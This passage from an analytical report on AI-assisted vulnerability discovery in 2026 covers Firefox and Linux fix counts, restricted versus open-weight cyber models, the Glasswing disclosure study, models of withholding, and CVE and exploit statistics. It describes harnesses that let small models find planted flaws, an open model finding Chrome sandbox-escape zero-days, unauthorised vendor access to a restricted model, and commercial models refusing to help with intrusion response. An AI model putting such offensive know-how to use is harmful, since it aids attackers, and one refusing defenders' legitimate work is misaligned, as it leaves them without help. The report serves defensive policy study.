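The rise from 22 to 271 almost certainly reflects a better model and a larger search, since Firefox cannot have gained that many flaws in two releases. It also gives a rough upper limit on the share of flaws the earlier search found. If both searches covered the same code, Opus 4.6 found at most 22 of 293 flaws, or 8%. If all 81 flaws found by GPT-6 Cyber were already there during Mythos Preview's first search, that search found at most 271 of 352, or 77%. This is a large improvement, but the true figure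 could be far lower, because the 81 include only high-severity flaws and GPT-6 Cyber must have missed some.

Adding up the rows would count some flaws twice. The 423 fixes in April presumably include most of the 271. Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026) credits a researcher at OpenAI with finding several flaws, mostly in the part of the browser that runs JavaScript, so some of GPT-6 Cyber's 81 may be among the 77.

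*Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains that Mozilla also changed how it counts flaws. It used to group memory flaws found by its own staff under a single catalogue entry, but now publishes a separate advisory for each. The old practice could make a release appear to have far fewer flaws than it did. One reader of Schneier's post found only three entries for version 150 that credited Claude, although that release fixed 271 of the model's findings. The number of advisories would therefore rise between spring and autumn even if the number of fixes stayed the same. Braun and Kerschbaumer warn against judging security by such counts, because companies do not have to publish entries for flaws they find themselves.

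Firefox has also released new versions more often since September, so each release covers less time. Versions 158 and 159 came out about two weeks apart. If version 158 also covered about two weeks, the two releases contained 244 fixes from roughly four weeks, compared with 423 in April. That looks like a decline, and it would be larger if some of the April fixes came from a backlog of easy findings. However, the number of fixes rose from 77 to 167 between the two releases, and two data points that far apart are weak evidence of a trend.

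Six months after the first big search, Firefox was still getting dozens of security fixes a week. Mozilla could still be right, because it said only that defenders were entering a world where they could find every flaw. Two measurements would test that claim much better. Mozilla could run the same model again, with the same budget, on code it has already searched and fixed. It could also publish when each newly found flaw entered the code, as Ozment and Schechter did for OpenBSD. The older flaws would be nearly gone if most of those fixed in October came from code written in 2026, but not if most were ten years old.

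### Signs from Linux and other projects

The best sign that the flood of AI-prompted patches is subsiding comes from Linus Torvalds, who is unusually well placed to notice because he created Linux and still oversees its kernel. Hendrix and Faler cite a 9 November report in The Register that he sees signs the flood has peaked.

But the refilling-stock model predicts a peak after any big improvement in tools, whether or not the stock ever runs out. The number of patches could also drop because contributors have got better at avoiding duplicates or have moved on to other software. OpenAI had announced 1,724 confirmed Linux flaws only five days before the report on Torvalds's remark. If most of those were old, the kernel still contained many old flaws after more than half a year of intense searching.

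Curl, where Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw, better supports the idea that flaws run out. Chrome falls in between, with 52 fixes in the late-October update that Arghire describes. Size and purpose may explain these differences. Curl transfers data, while a kernel or a browser does thousands of things and changes constantly. A project like curl may well get close to zero known and findable flaws years before Linux does.

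### What refills the stock

Even a perfect search of existing code can't find flaws in code that hasn't been written yet. Of the 140 OpenBSD flaws that Ozment and Schechter studied, 53 were introduced in versions released after the study began. Version 2.4 had the highest rate, with 33 flaws per million new or changed lines, compared with 8.6 per million in the original code. It added OpenSSL and a program for exchanging encryption keys, so the developers introduced flaws along with new security features, though these features may also have attracted more people looking for flaws. Shi and colleagues found that the number of flaws per line of new code rose and fell without a clear trend in both OpenBSD and Firefox. The developers had not become reliably better at writing new code, and both programs became safer mainly because people kept repairing the old code.

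Faulty fixes also keep the number of flaws up, because a fix that fails, or that removes one flaw and adds another, leaves the total unchanged. In the simple model, the stock of flaws settles at 200, but it would settle at about 222 if one fix in ten were faulty, and at 400 if half were. About half of the AI-written patches that 1Password tested failed, though they were for unusually difficult flaws. At that failure rate, a team could double its number of patches and still have as many flaws as before.

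AI-written code could matter more than either of these. Suppose AI lets a company write four times as much code with the same number of flaws per line. If the company's checks used to stop 80% of new flaws before release, they now have to stop 95% to keep the number that reach users the same. That may be achievable, because the models that write the code can also review it. But when AI agents rewrote old C programs in Rust, the new versions failed many of the tests the agents had not seen. Few of those failures would be vulnerabilities, but they show that code that reads well and passes its own tests can still contain many errors.

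Mozilla warns in a footnote that as AI takes on more of the development work, programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and their flaws could become more complex at least as fast as models get better at finding them. The claim that defenders can find every flaw depends on Firefox being comprehensible, and Mozilla says critical software has to stay that way. Geer had a similar worry in 2014, after hearing about web applications of more than two gigabytes with 20,000 variables, which only a machine could have written. Geer wrote that machines that create flaws might change the case for buying up all flaws, but that it was too early to know whether they would strengthen or weaken it.

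Whether the supply of flaws grows or shrinks probably depends on how people use the models. A project that requires small changes, simple designs and a review before each release could reduce its stock of flaws even as it writes more code. A company that accepts whatever passes the tests may accumulate flaws faster than anyone can look for them.

### Software that nobody maintains

Firefox, Linux, OpenBSD and curl all have people who want to fix them. The Firefox team worked around the clock on the findings from February onwards and told other teams that they might have to put everything else aside. Most software has no such team. Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD partly because it was a best case. If its flaws had shown no sign of running out, flaws in less careful projects presumably would not run out either. OpenBSD's flaws did decline, but that is little evidence that flaws would decline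 in those other projects.

The home router with the 2019 version of the image library is unusual in that its supply of flaws is finite, because nobody adds code to it. But nobody fixes its flaws either. Searching it exhaustively without repairing it makes matters worse, because attackers can use each newly discovered flaw for as long as the router stays plugged in.

Rescorla's rule is hard to apply when old and new devices share code. Once a flaw in the router is public, attacks on it never stop, so P is enormous and silence looks like the better choice. But millions of phones that use the same image library would have the fix within days, so for them P is small and the case for reporting is strong. Ozment and Schechter's data suggest that old and new software commonly share code, since at least 61% of the code in the last OpenBSD version they studied had not changed in 7.5 years. The researcher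 who found the library's flaw could not report it for the phones alone, because the published fix that protected them also showed attackers where to look in the router.

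## How much time restricted release buys

Restricting a model helps defenders only while attackers have nothing comparable. In June 2026 Anthropic predicted that others could release models of Mythos Preview's class within six to twelve months, and one that came close arrived in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on 14 August that Z.ai, a Chinese AI company, had trained its open-weight model GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities. Because Z.ai considered the model so capable, it held back the weights for two weeks and let only selected security partners use it. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it then released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify the model. The release came less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

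GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are close in their ability to build exploits. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic test in which GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for browser flaws in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. Chance could easily explain that difference if both models had the same number of attempts. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* adds that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, using fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. A published fix shows where the flaw was, so neither result measures how well GLM-5.3 finds unknown flaws.

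### How far open models lag behind

"SoK" stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of review common in computer security. Lbath and colleagues collected more than 50,000 sources on AI systems that find, confirm or repair vulnerabilities. AI agents searched and scored the sources, and two of the researchers checked every entry in the resulting timeline. They rated each system by how much of the work it did without human help, on a scale modelled on the levels of driving automation. At the level in the table below, a system completes the whole task on a given program by itself. The researchers call a system "capable" if most of its results are correct, and "expert" if they are correct as often as an expert's, or about nine times in ten.

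The table shows how many months after the first such system a comparable one became available to the public or as an open-weight model.

| Task | Capable: public | Capable: open-weight | Expert: public | Expert: open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | 5.0 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 13.7 |
| Confirming flaws | 2.3 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 13.7 |
| Writing patches | 0.2 | 9.5* | none yet | none yet |
| Checking patches | 6.4 | 11.8* | none yet | none yet |

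The figures with an asterisk rest on benchmarks or inference, and the others on results with real software. Lbath and colleagues regard these delays as upper bounds, because a model may have an ability for months before anyone documents it on real software. But the first system's ability may also have gone undocumented, especially inside a company, which would make the true delay longer. Some of the dates also depend heavily on a single source. Without the earliest source at either end, the five-month delay for finding flaws could be anywhere from 2.8 to 9.9 months.

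The delays are a poor measure of what restriction achieves, because they all start in 2025, before Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. That model stood out for its expert accuracy on code that people and fuzzers had already examined for years. The review dates this ability to May 2026, and by 7 November no public or open-weight system had shown it on real software. An open-weight model may already have it, since GLM-5.3 nearly matches Mythos Preview at exploitation, but nobody had documented that by then.

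The "expert" rating also doesn't measure recall, the share of existing flaws that a system finds. An open-weight model with that rating may therefore be far less useful to both attackers and defenders than one that finds most flaws.

Giving every model the same tests avoids the problem of undocumented abilities. Lbath and colleagues compared models' published scores on twelve security benchmarks and found that open-weight models took about 7.6 months (95% interval 5.4 to 10) to reach the scores of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

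Other estimates are mostly shorter. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's earlier model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. It got only as far as a model released almost seven months before it in the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found a lag of about four months. Epoch AI puts the lag at six to seven months in cybersecurity and four months in general ability.

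A few months can make a big difference at the current rate of progress. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a study by Lyptus Research that measures models by how long their hardest tasks would take a human expert. That time has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models are about 5.7 months behind the best closed models, so they can handle tasks about half as long.

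AISI warned that its estimate was not a prediction of how soon open models would match the unusually large jump made by Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 has since matched that jump on at least one exploitation test. Open models can also cost less to run. One full attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. The models' safeguards barely interfered with the tests.

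### Restricting the model but not the harness

These estimates compare models, but what an attacker can do also depends on the harness. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that restricting models is necessary but not sufficient.

In one experiment, researchers planted nine flaws in a C program of about 550 lines, along with harmless code that looked dangerous. They searched it with a model of only 1.2 billion parameters, which can run on a laptop. The software around the model gave several copies of it different roles and added patterns that match risky code, hand-written test inputs and a standard tool that detects memory errors. This system found all nine flaws in about four minutes. Without the patterns and hand-written inputs, the same model pointed to two of the nine faulty lines and could not trigger any of the flaws.

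The harness clearly accounted for most of the result. However, people searching for unknown flaws cannot write test inputs for them in advance. Riegler and colleagues had improved their harness over five versions using the same nine flaws, and they accept that the perfect score does not generalise. Their argument depends on the same model finding nine flaws with the harness and none without it, which shows that a model's test score can reflect its harness. The experiment does not show that a weak model in a good harness can replace Mythos Preview.

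AgentFlow, a system that automatically searches for better harnesses, is more relevant evidence. Riegler and colleagues report that it used an open-weight model to find ten zero-days in a widely used web browser, and that the browser's maker confirmed all ten. Two were critical flaws that let an attacker escape the browser's isolated process. Lbath and colleagues identify the browser as Chrome and the model as Kimi K2.5, and date the result to April 2026, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. So an openly available model could already find serious flaws in a heavily tested browser when the restricted release began.

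Ten flaws are far fewer than Anthropic reported, and finding them took a week on 192 graphics processors. Renting those processors at $2 to $3 each per hour would cost between $65,000 and $97,000. A government or large criminal group could easily afford this, but few casual attackers could.

Riegler and colleagues agree that restriction buys time, but mainly against particular exploit chains in particular products. They doubt that it delays the general ability by much, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about the same as Mythos Preview on AISI's expert tasks within weeks. Their argument is weaker than it looks, because GPT-5.5 was also a closed model whose developer could monitor and block its users.

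A second objection is that good harnesses take expertise to build, so a typical attacker without a frontier model has very little capability. Riegler and colleagues agree, but point out that policymakers worry most about states and organised criminals, who have that expertise. Once somebody publishes a harness, others can use it too.

The argument by Riegler and colleagues also supports restriction in one respect. A developer's tests show only what a model can do with the developer's own prompts and harness, so the results are a lower bound on its capabilities. Someone with a better harness may get much more out of the same model, and nobody can recall open weights once that happens. The researchers acknowledge that this is a good reason for caution before release.

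### What the members of Project Glasswing did with the time

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* compares organisations that had early access to Mythos Preview with companies that could not get it. The first group is Glasswing's twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, which could not join because Anthropic has barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025. For each firm, the study counts the vulnerabilities disclosed each month from October 2025 to September 2026.

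It then compares how much the two groups changed. Suppose a member's disclosures rise from 30 to 72 a month, a factor of 2.4, while a Chinese firm's rise from 5 to 6, a factor of 1.2. Dividing 2.4 by 1.2 gives 2, so Glasswing's estimated effect is a doubling of disclosures. This estimate is valid only if disclosures in both groups would have grown at the same proportional rate without the project.

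The study estimates that access increased members' disclosures by about 120%, or about 36 additional vulnerabilities per member per month. Disclosures of high-impact vulnerabilities rose by about 150%, and disclosures of vulnerabilities that an attacker can use remotely without a password roughly doubled. Memory flaws, which AI tools find most easily, accounted for only part of the increase. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, rose about as much.

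Several checks support the comparison:

- The two groups showed no clear difference in trend before members got access.
- An imaginary launch one year earlier had no measurable effect.
- Allowing members their own long-run trend still leaves an increase of about 100%.
- Leaving out any one member gives an increase of between 100% and about 140%.
- Chinese firms published more of their own flaws after the launch, so a tightening of Chinese disclosure rules is unlikely to explain the result.

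A second comparison, with 26 large firms outside China, shows an increase of only about 40%, with weaker evidence. It ends in May because some of those firms may have joined when the project expanded in June. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the effect relative to Chinese firms was also small at first, about 27% in the first month of access and 68% in the second.

How much of the increase came from Mythos Preview is less certain. Members' own teams went from finding about 4 flaws per member per month to 32, which is strong evidence that access helped. But reports from outside researchers, who did not have the model, also roughly tripled, and many came from people with no credited reports in 2024. Public AI tools may have helped these newcomers. If they searched American products more than Chinese ones, the comparison would wrongly count some of their findings as an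 effect of Glasswing.

After the launch, experienced outside researchers shifted from members' code to other companies' code. The study follows 7,237 people and teams credited with at least one flaw in 2024. Compared with researchers who had never worked on members' code, those who had worked only on it reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese companies. They were no more likely to stop reporting. Some of Glasswing's benefit may therefore have reached companies without access. However, the decline in reports on members' code may partly continue a drift that began in 2025, and it was small in absolute terms. Even researchers who had done most of their work on that code reported only about one fewer flaw in it every two years.

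Members did not become slower at fixing flaws that outsiders reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which buys vulnerabilities and passes them to software makers. This is reassuring, but it covers only flaws that members fixed and disclosed. Anthropic said that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, and most were still undisclosed. The study's estimate works out to about 470 additional disclosures a month across all 13 members. At that rate, disclosing 10,000 flaws would take almost two years. The backlog may be smaller than this suggests, because Anthropic has other partners and companies can fix flaws without publishing an entry.

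The effect on attacks matters most for judging restriction, but it is also the least clear result. The share of members' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds relative to Chinese firms, from 1.4%. But the number exploited within three months of disclosure stayed at about 6.5 a month after the launch. For example, if attackers exploit 10 of 500 disclosed flaws and later 10 of 1,000, the share halves even though attacks have not fallen.

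Attackers were therefore not using the additional flaws at the time, and the study cannot show whether they would have used them later. It also found no fall in the number of zero-days that attackers exploited in members' products. Attackers exploit only about four of these a month, and they had probably developed most of those used between April and September before the launch, so even a large benefit would be hard to detect in six months. The data also end only about two months after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3. A head start is mainly meant to prevent attacks that become possible once comparable models spread, and most of those would come later.

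### Whom the delay holds back

Withholding a model delays defenders as well as attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as intelligence services, can steal a model's weights, train their own model on its outputs, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign model. Ordinary defenders, such as volunteer maintainers, often have none of these options. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easily available.

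In the model, each group obtains a good enough substitute at a random time. If a group does so at rate λ per year, its average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that it still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). Releasing the withheld model now would give the group an expected gain of

*q* × e^(−λ*t*)

at time *t*, where *q* is how useful the model is to that group. In Commey's illustrative baseline, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After a year, a sophisticated attacker has a 39% chance of still being without a substitute, while a defender has a 50% chance. If the model is equally useful to both, withholding it costs defenders more. But opportunistic attackers may have almost no other way to get such a model, so withholding it holds back nearly all of them.

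When attackers have several independent routes, the rates of those routes add up. Suppose theft takes four years on average, copying through the model's outputs takes two, and waiting for a comparable foreign model takes one. The combined rate is 0.25 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.75 per year, so the average wait is about seven months. Preventing theft completely would extend that only to eight months. Some routes can be very quick. One group got into Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors. Better security at a single developer does little to delay attackers once a comparable open-weight model is available.

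Commey also models a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model some time before everyone else. Suppose they get protection in place at rate μ, attackers obtain a substitute at rate λ, and the window lasts for a time τ. The chance that protection is in place before both the attackers' substitute and the public release is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

If attackers take eight months on average to find a substitute for the restricted model, and the restriction lasts six months, defenders who need twelve months on average for repairs have a 29% chance of finishing in time. Restricting the model indefinitely would raise this only to 40%, because attackers would often find a substitute first. Defenders who need four months on average would have a 60% chance even with the six-month restriction. In this example, faster repair therefore helps much more than a longer restriction.

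Commey's warning that restriction can favour attackers depends on sophisticated attackers finding substitutes sooner than defenders do. Commey models the two groups' waiting times as independent, but an open-weight release gives both groups a substitute at once. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to investigate an intrusion when commercial models refused to help. Defenders are at a disadvantage mainly before such a release, when attackers can steal a model or buy access illegally, and afterwards if the defenders lack the staff or computing power to use the released model. According to a news report by Baptista and Chen, Z.ai made a similar case for GLM-5.3, arguing that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools too.

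Whether withholding does more good than harm overall depends on much else, including how much damage opportunistic attackers would do and how much protection thousands of additional defenders would provide. Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

| Policy | Best in this share of cases |
|---|---|
| Immediate open-weight release with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window, then open-weight release | 31.3% |
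| Permanently controlled access | 18.3% |
| Immediate open-weight release with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These percentages depend on the ranges of assumptions Commey used, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. It did best when misuse was severe and sophisticated attackers were slow to find substitutes. Comparable models arrive in four to eight months, so the second condition seems unlikely to hold for long.

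### What a temporary lead can achieve

Suppose defenders have used a restricted model to find a set of flaws, and attackers will find the same ones once they get a comparable model. If maintainers fix 60% of the flaws before then, and 70% of users install each fix, exposure falls by 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%, counting every flaw on every user's machine equally. Unfixed flaws account for 40 percentage points of the remaining 58%, and uninstalled fixes account for the other 18. Users who haven't installed a fix may even be worse off once it is public.

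Fixing 60% of the flaws and getting 70% of users to install the fixes would remove 42% of the exposure. Fixing 80% of the flaws, with the same share of users installing the fixes, would remove 56%. Fixing 60% but getting 90% of users to install the fixes would remove 54%. If defenders found only half of the flaws that attackers will find, the original 42% would fall to 21%.

The actual early figures for open-source software were worse. By 22 May, maintainers had fixed 75 of about 530 reported serious flaws, or 14%. If 70% of users had installed those fixes, about 10% of the exposure would have been removed after six weeks.

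Even so, restricting release has a lasting benefit, because the flaws that defenders fix during the delay are gone for good. When a much better tool first appears, it reveals flaws that have built up over decades, and defenders have to clear that backlog only once. If they fix 20% of the remaining flaws it can find each month, a four-month lead removes 59% of them and an eight-month lead removes 83%. Developers can then use the same tool to check new code before they release it. By the time attackers get a comparable tool, most of the flaws it could have found in well-maintained software may no longer exist.

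Defenders can also regain their lead with each new generation of models. Two months before GLM-5.3 appeared, Anthropic had given a newer model, Mythos 5, to a small group of defenders, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6 Cyber in November. If defenders get each new generation first, attackers who rely on open models will keep searching code that defenders have already searched with a better model. Each lead then has to last only long enough to fix the vulnerabilities found with the new model. This is the best argument for restriction, and the measured lags don't contradict it. However, maintainers need access to the model and enough people to fix what they find, and restriction offers little protection against a government that has an equally good model.

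Anthropic's restrictions also exclude some of the companies whose products most need repair. Router makers such as Tenda and TOTOLINK are among the Chinese firms with the most disclosed vulnerabilities. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, most of the flaws that attackers exploit in Chinese products are in routers and cameras, which the attackers combine into large networks of infected devices. Many of these devices are in homes and offices. Unless the manufacturers were among Z.ai's selected partners, they got GLM-5.3 on the same day as the attackers.

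## What disclosure, patching and attack statistics show

By the end of August 2026, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a model about as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits. If such models had already caused a surge in attacks, it should appear in public statistics on how many flaws become public, how many machines get the fixes, and how many flaws attackers use. These numbers are hard to combine because they come from different organisations with different methods and commercial interests.

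### Flaws disclosed

An authorised organisation adds a flaw to the CVE catalogue by giving it a number and publishing a description. Several hundred organisations can do this, and many are software companies that number flaws in their own products.

The count that passed 100,000 on 13 November came from VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities and attacks on them. Another counter, CVE.ICU, had reached 97,664 by the next morning, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. By either count, the year's total was already more than double that of 2025, with six weeks left.

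Disclosures also accelerated during the year. Google's threat researchers counted 5,045 in January and 10,740 in August, as Greig (2026) reports in *Google*. In late September CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, put the year's total so far at more than 67,000, and experts projected 96,000 by the end of December. If CISA's and CVE.ICU's counts are comparable, about 30,000 more entries appeared over roughly the next two months, and the total had passed the projection by mid-November.

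The number of flaws Microsoft fixed each month grew even faster. The 622 it fixed in July were a record at the time. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) reports that Talos, Cisco's threat research unit, counted about 100 a month before June, 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Talos counted 1,095 in November, according to *November’s Patch Tuesday Clears 64 Critical Vulnerabilities* (gHale, 2026). *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (Krebs, 2026) gives 1,093 for November and more than 5,100 for the year.

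But *Microsoft Breaks Another Patch Tuesday Record with 1235 Flaws* (Muncaster, 2026) gives 1,235 for the same November release. Depending on the count, Microsoft's total either fell by almost a quarter from October to November or rose to a record. Counts often differ in whether they include flaws in other companies' code or fixes Microsoft released earlier in the month.

CVE totals depend on publishing habits as well as on how many flaws people find. Mozilla's switch from grouped entries to separate ones raised its total without any change in Firefox. Linux kernel developers have assigned their own CVE numbers since 2024, and they give one to almost any bug fix that might affect security. Researchers want entries because they bring credit and sometimes a reward, whereas a company that finds a flaw in its own product can fix it without publishing one. A single entry can also cover a flaw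 that affects many programs. The flaw in the invented image library would get one entry, though hundreds of programs include the library.

An entry's date can also be later than the date the flaw was found. Notes from a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026) list number assignment among the steps strained by the volume of reports. Some of November's entries may therefore describe flaws found in the summer.

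Some companies account for much of the growth. Google's Chrome browser had 194 entries in all of 2025 and 378 by mid-May 2026, according to Cyber Daily (2026). Greig adds that a few companies, including Oracle and the router maker TOTOLINK, published many of the year's disclosures. A business that uses none of these products may have seen a much smaller increase than the totals suggest.

### How much of the growth comes from AI

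KIberblick reports that Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the new entries to AI-assisted searching, but few entries record the use of AI. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* identifies 1,061 AI-found vulnerabilities from the first half of 2026. The report's ratio of exploited flaws to entries implies that the catalogue grew by about 35,400 entries in those six months. The Next Web reports that this was 45% more than in the previous half-year, an increase of about 11,000. The identified AI findings therefore explain only about a tenth of the increase. Either AI found many more flaws than the records credit to it, or something else caused most of the increase. Bressers's explanation is more plausible, because finders need not disclose their tools and nothing else changed nearly as much.

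Anthropic's own contribution is surprisingly small. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) attributes 442 CVE entries to the company by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. Anthropic's public ledger, which records its findings in open-source software, then looked like this:

| Status in Anthropic's ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| All findings | 37,966 |
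| Made public | 7,349 |
| Marked as duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

VulnCheck concludes that the project overwhelms maintainers with findings of little value. For example, the curl project did not accept 19 of 34 published reports as vulnerabilities. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) accepts part of this criticism but objects that the ledger covers only open-source software. When partners such as Microsoft and Cisco use the model to find flaws in their own products and fix them quietly, those fixes never appear in the ledger. Its 442 entries are a poor measure of Project Glasswing as a whole but still good evidence about what happened in open source.

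### Flaws fixed and installed

Nobody keeps a central record of which machines have which fixes. Microsoft's monthly total counts the fixes available to users, whether or not they have installed them. Most estimates of installation come from security companies that scan their customers' networks. Those customers pay somebody to look for unpatched machines, so they probably patch better than average. The estimates also leave out almost all home routers.

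The best-known estimates are in the annual breach report by Verizon, the American telecommunications company. Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In* summarises the 2026 edition. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as known to be under attack, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to patch rose to 43 days, and organisations had 45% more critical vulnerabilities to deal with.

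Those figures suggest that repair capacity hardly changed. If an organisation had 100 serious flaws to fix in the earlier year, it would have fixed 38. A year later it would have had 145 and fixed 26% of them, which is again about 38. This check is rough, because the 45% increase covers a broader group of flaws than CISA's list. Still, a team with the same number of staff and more work would show this decline in the share of flaws fixed.

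If the 43-day median covers only completed repairs, it leaves out machines that were never fixed, and the real delay is longer. "Fully fixed" is also a strict standard, since a company that has patched 99 of its 100 servers does not meet it. Verizon's reporting year normally ends in October, so the figures probably predate Mythos Preview, and organisations were already falling behind before the surge of 2026.

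Open-source maintainers had fixed 75 of the flaws Anthropic had reported by 22 May and 217 by early November, or about 26 more a month. Between the beginning of September and early November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings to the ledger but only 15 fixes. Some of the delay may be in recording fixes, and many findings were still private. But even if all 217 fixes were for published findings, maintainers had fixed only 3% of the published findings.

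Large companies can hire people to patch flaws. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch those that Mythos had found, according to Hendrix and Faler. If the contractors worked full-time for a year at $100 an hour, the low end of the range that Pesoli and colleagues used for expert validation, they would cost about $200 million. Volunteer maintainers and small hospitals can't spend anywhere near that much. Dontje likewise describes the pressure on larger software makers as manageable for now, while reports flood open-source projects.

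Patching faster also has risks, and reporters have linked several outages in November to hurried patches. But waiting can be dangerous. After attackers exploited a flaw in Drupal, a system for building websites, CISA gave federal agencies three days to patch it, according to *Drupal Flaw Found by Anthropic Scanner Exploited in Attacks* (Kovacs, 2026). The median organisation in Verizon's data would have needed about 14 times as long.

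### Flaws exploited

A flaw enters the third series when somebody finds evidence that attackers have used it, such as traces on a victim's machines or an attempt to exploit it on a decoy server. CISA adds a flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue only if the flaw has a CVE number, the evidence is reliable and users can do something about it. VulnCheck accepts a wider range of evidence and has a much longer list, to which it added 884 flaws in 2025.

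Counting published exploits would exaggerate the danger, because an exploit can be published without being used in an attack. VulnCheck found more than 14,400 exploits for vulnerabilities with 2025 CVE identifiers, but much of the growth in exploits came from AI-generated code, some of which did not work.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, reports 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. That is a rise from about 10.5 a month to 18. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that exploited zero-days rose from eight a month to 11. The earlier rate of eight a month fits Google's previous count of 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, 43 of them in products for businesses, according to TechRadar's *Google reveals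 huge number of zero-days patched in 2025* (2026).

Google attributes the increase to the rapid exploitation of flaws that already had fixes, rather than to a surge in zero-days. The figures only partly support this. Subtracting the 90 zero-days from the 127 flaws exploited in 2025 leaves 37 known flaws, or about three a month. In 2026 the rate was about seven a month, so exploitation of known flaws more than doubled, while that of zero-days rose by around 40%. But zero-days started from a higher level, so they still account for nearly half of the additional flaws.

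There were 22 exploited zero-days in August. Without that month, the monthly average for 2026 would be nine or ten, only slightly above the previous year's. Several discoveries may have happened to fall in the same month, or the increase could be an early sign of what happens when attackers get better models. Data from September onwards will be much more informative.

### Whether AI finds more dangerous flaws

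Google also compared flaws that AI had probably discovered with all the others. Half of the likely AI-found flaws allowed remote code execution, which means that an attacker can run programs on somebody else's machine over a network. Among the others, 26% did. The group rated the risk of each flaw on its own scale:

| Google's rating | Likely found by AI | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 39% | 69% |
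| Medium | 58% | 28% |
| Remainder, rated higher | 3% | 3% |

AI-found flaws were twice as likely to get a medium rating, but no more likely to be among the most dangerous. High-risk flaws increased from 131 in January to 350 in August, according to *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026). They remained about 3% of all disclosures, so their number rose mainly because the total did.

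Google thinks the differences largely reflect researchers' tendency to aim their AI agents at critical infrastructure rather than scan broadly. A person who searched only login systems would also find more serious flaws than one who searched at random. Google also warns that public data undercount AI discoveries. Some AI-found flaws must therefore be in the comparison group, which probably makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

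Attackers do not seem to prefer AI-found flaws. VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on 14 of its 1,061 AI-found flaws, or 1.3%, about the same as the 1.4% for vulnerabilities in general. With only 14 cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 0.8% to 2.2%. Many of these flaws were only a few months old, and attackers may yet exploit more of them. By 9 November VulnCheck knew of attacks on two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic, and the attacks on Drupal came later that month.

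Google treats the confirmed attacks on AI-found flaws as an early indicator rather than a trend. Its main example is a flaw that an AI agent autonomously discovered in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within a week.

### Talos and the gap between finding and attacking

Talos reaches a calmer conclusion than Google. *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026) reports that CVE entries were up 105% on the previous year at the end of September, but additions to CISA's list of exploited flaws were up only 37%. CISA's list had already grown by 30% the year before, when there was no comparable surge in discoveries. Attackers had exploited only three of the 975 flaws in Microsoft's September release. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton,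 2026) gives the October figure as one of 1,415.

Rosendahl also checked how often CISA listed a flaw on the day it became public. A same-day listing suggests that attackers were already using the flaw. CISA did this for 29% of the 2026 flaws on its list, barely more than in 2025. About a third of the flaws added in 2026 dated from 2025 or earlier. Rosendahl thinks this points to old machines that nobody has patched, not to a zero-day apocalypse.

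The available counts of exploited flaws all rose, but by very different amounts:

| Count | Earlier | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
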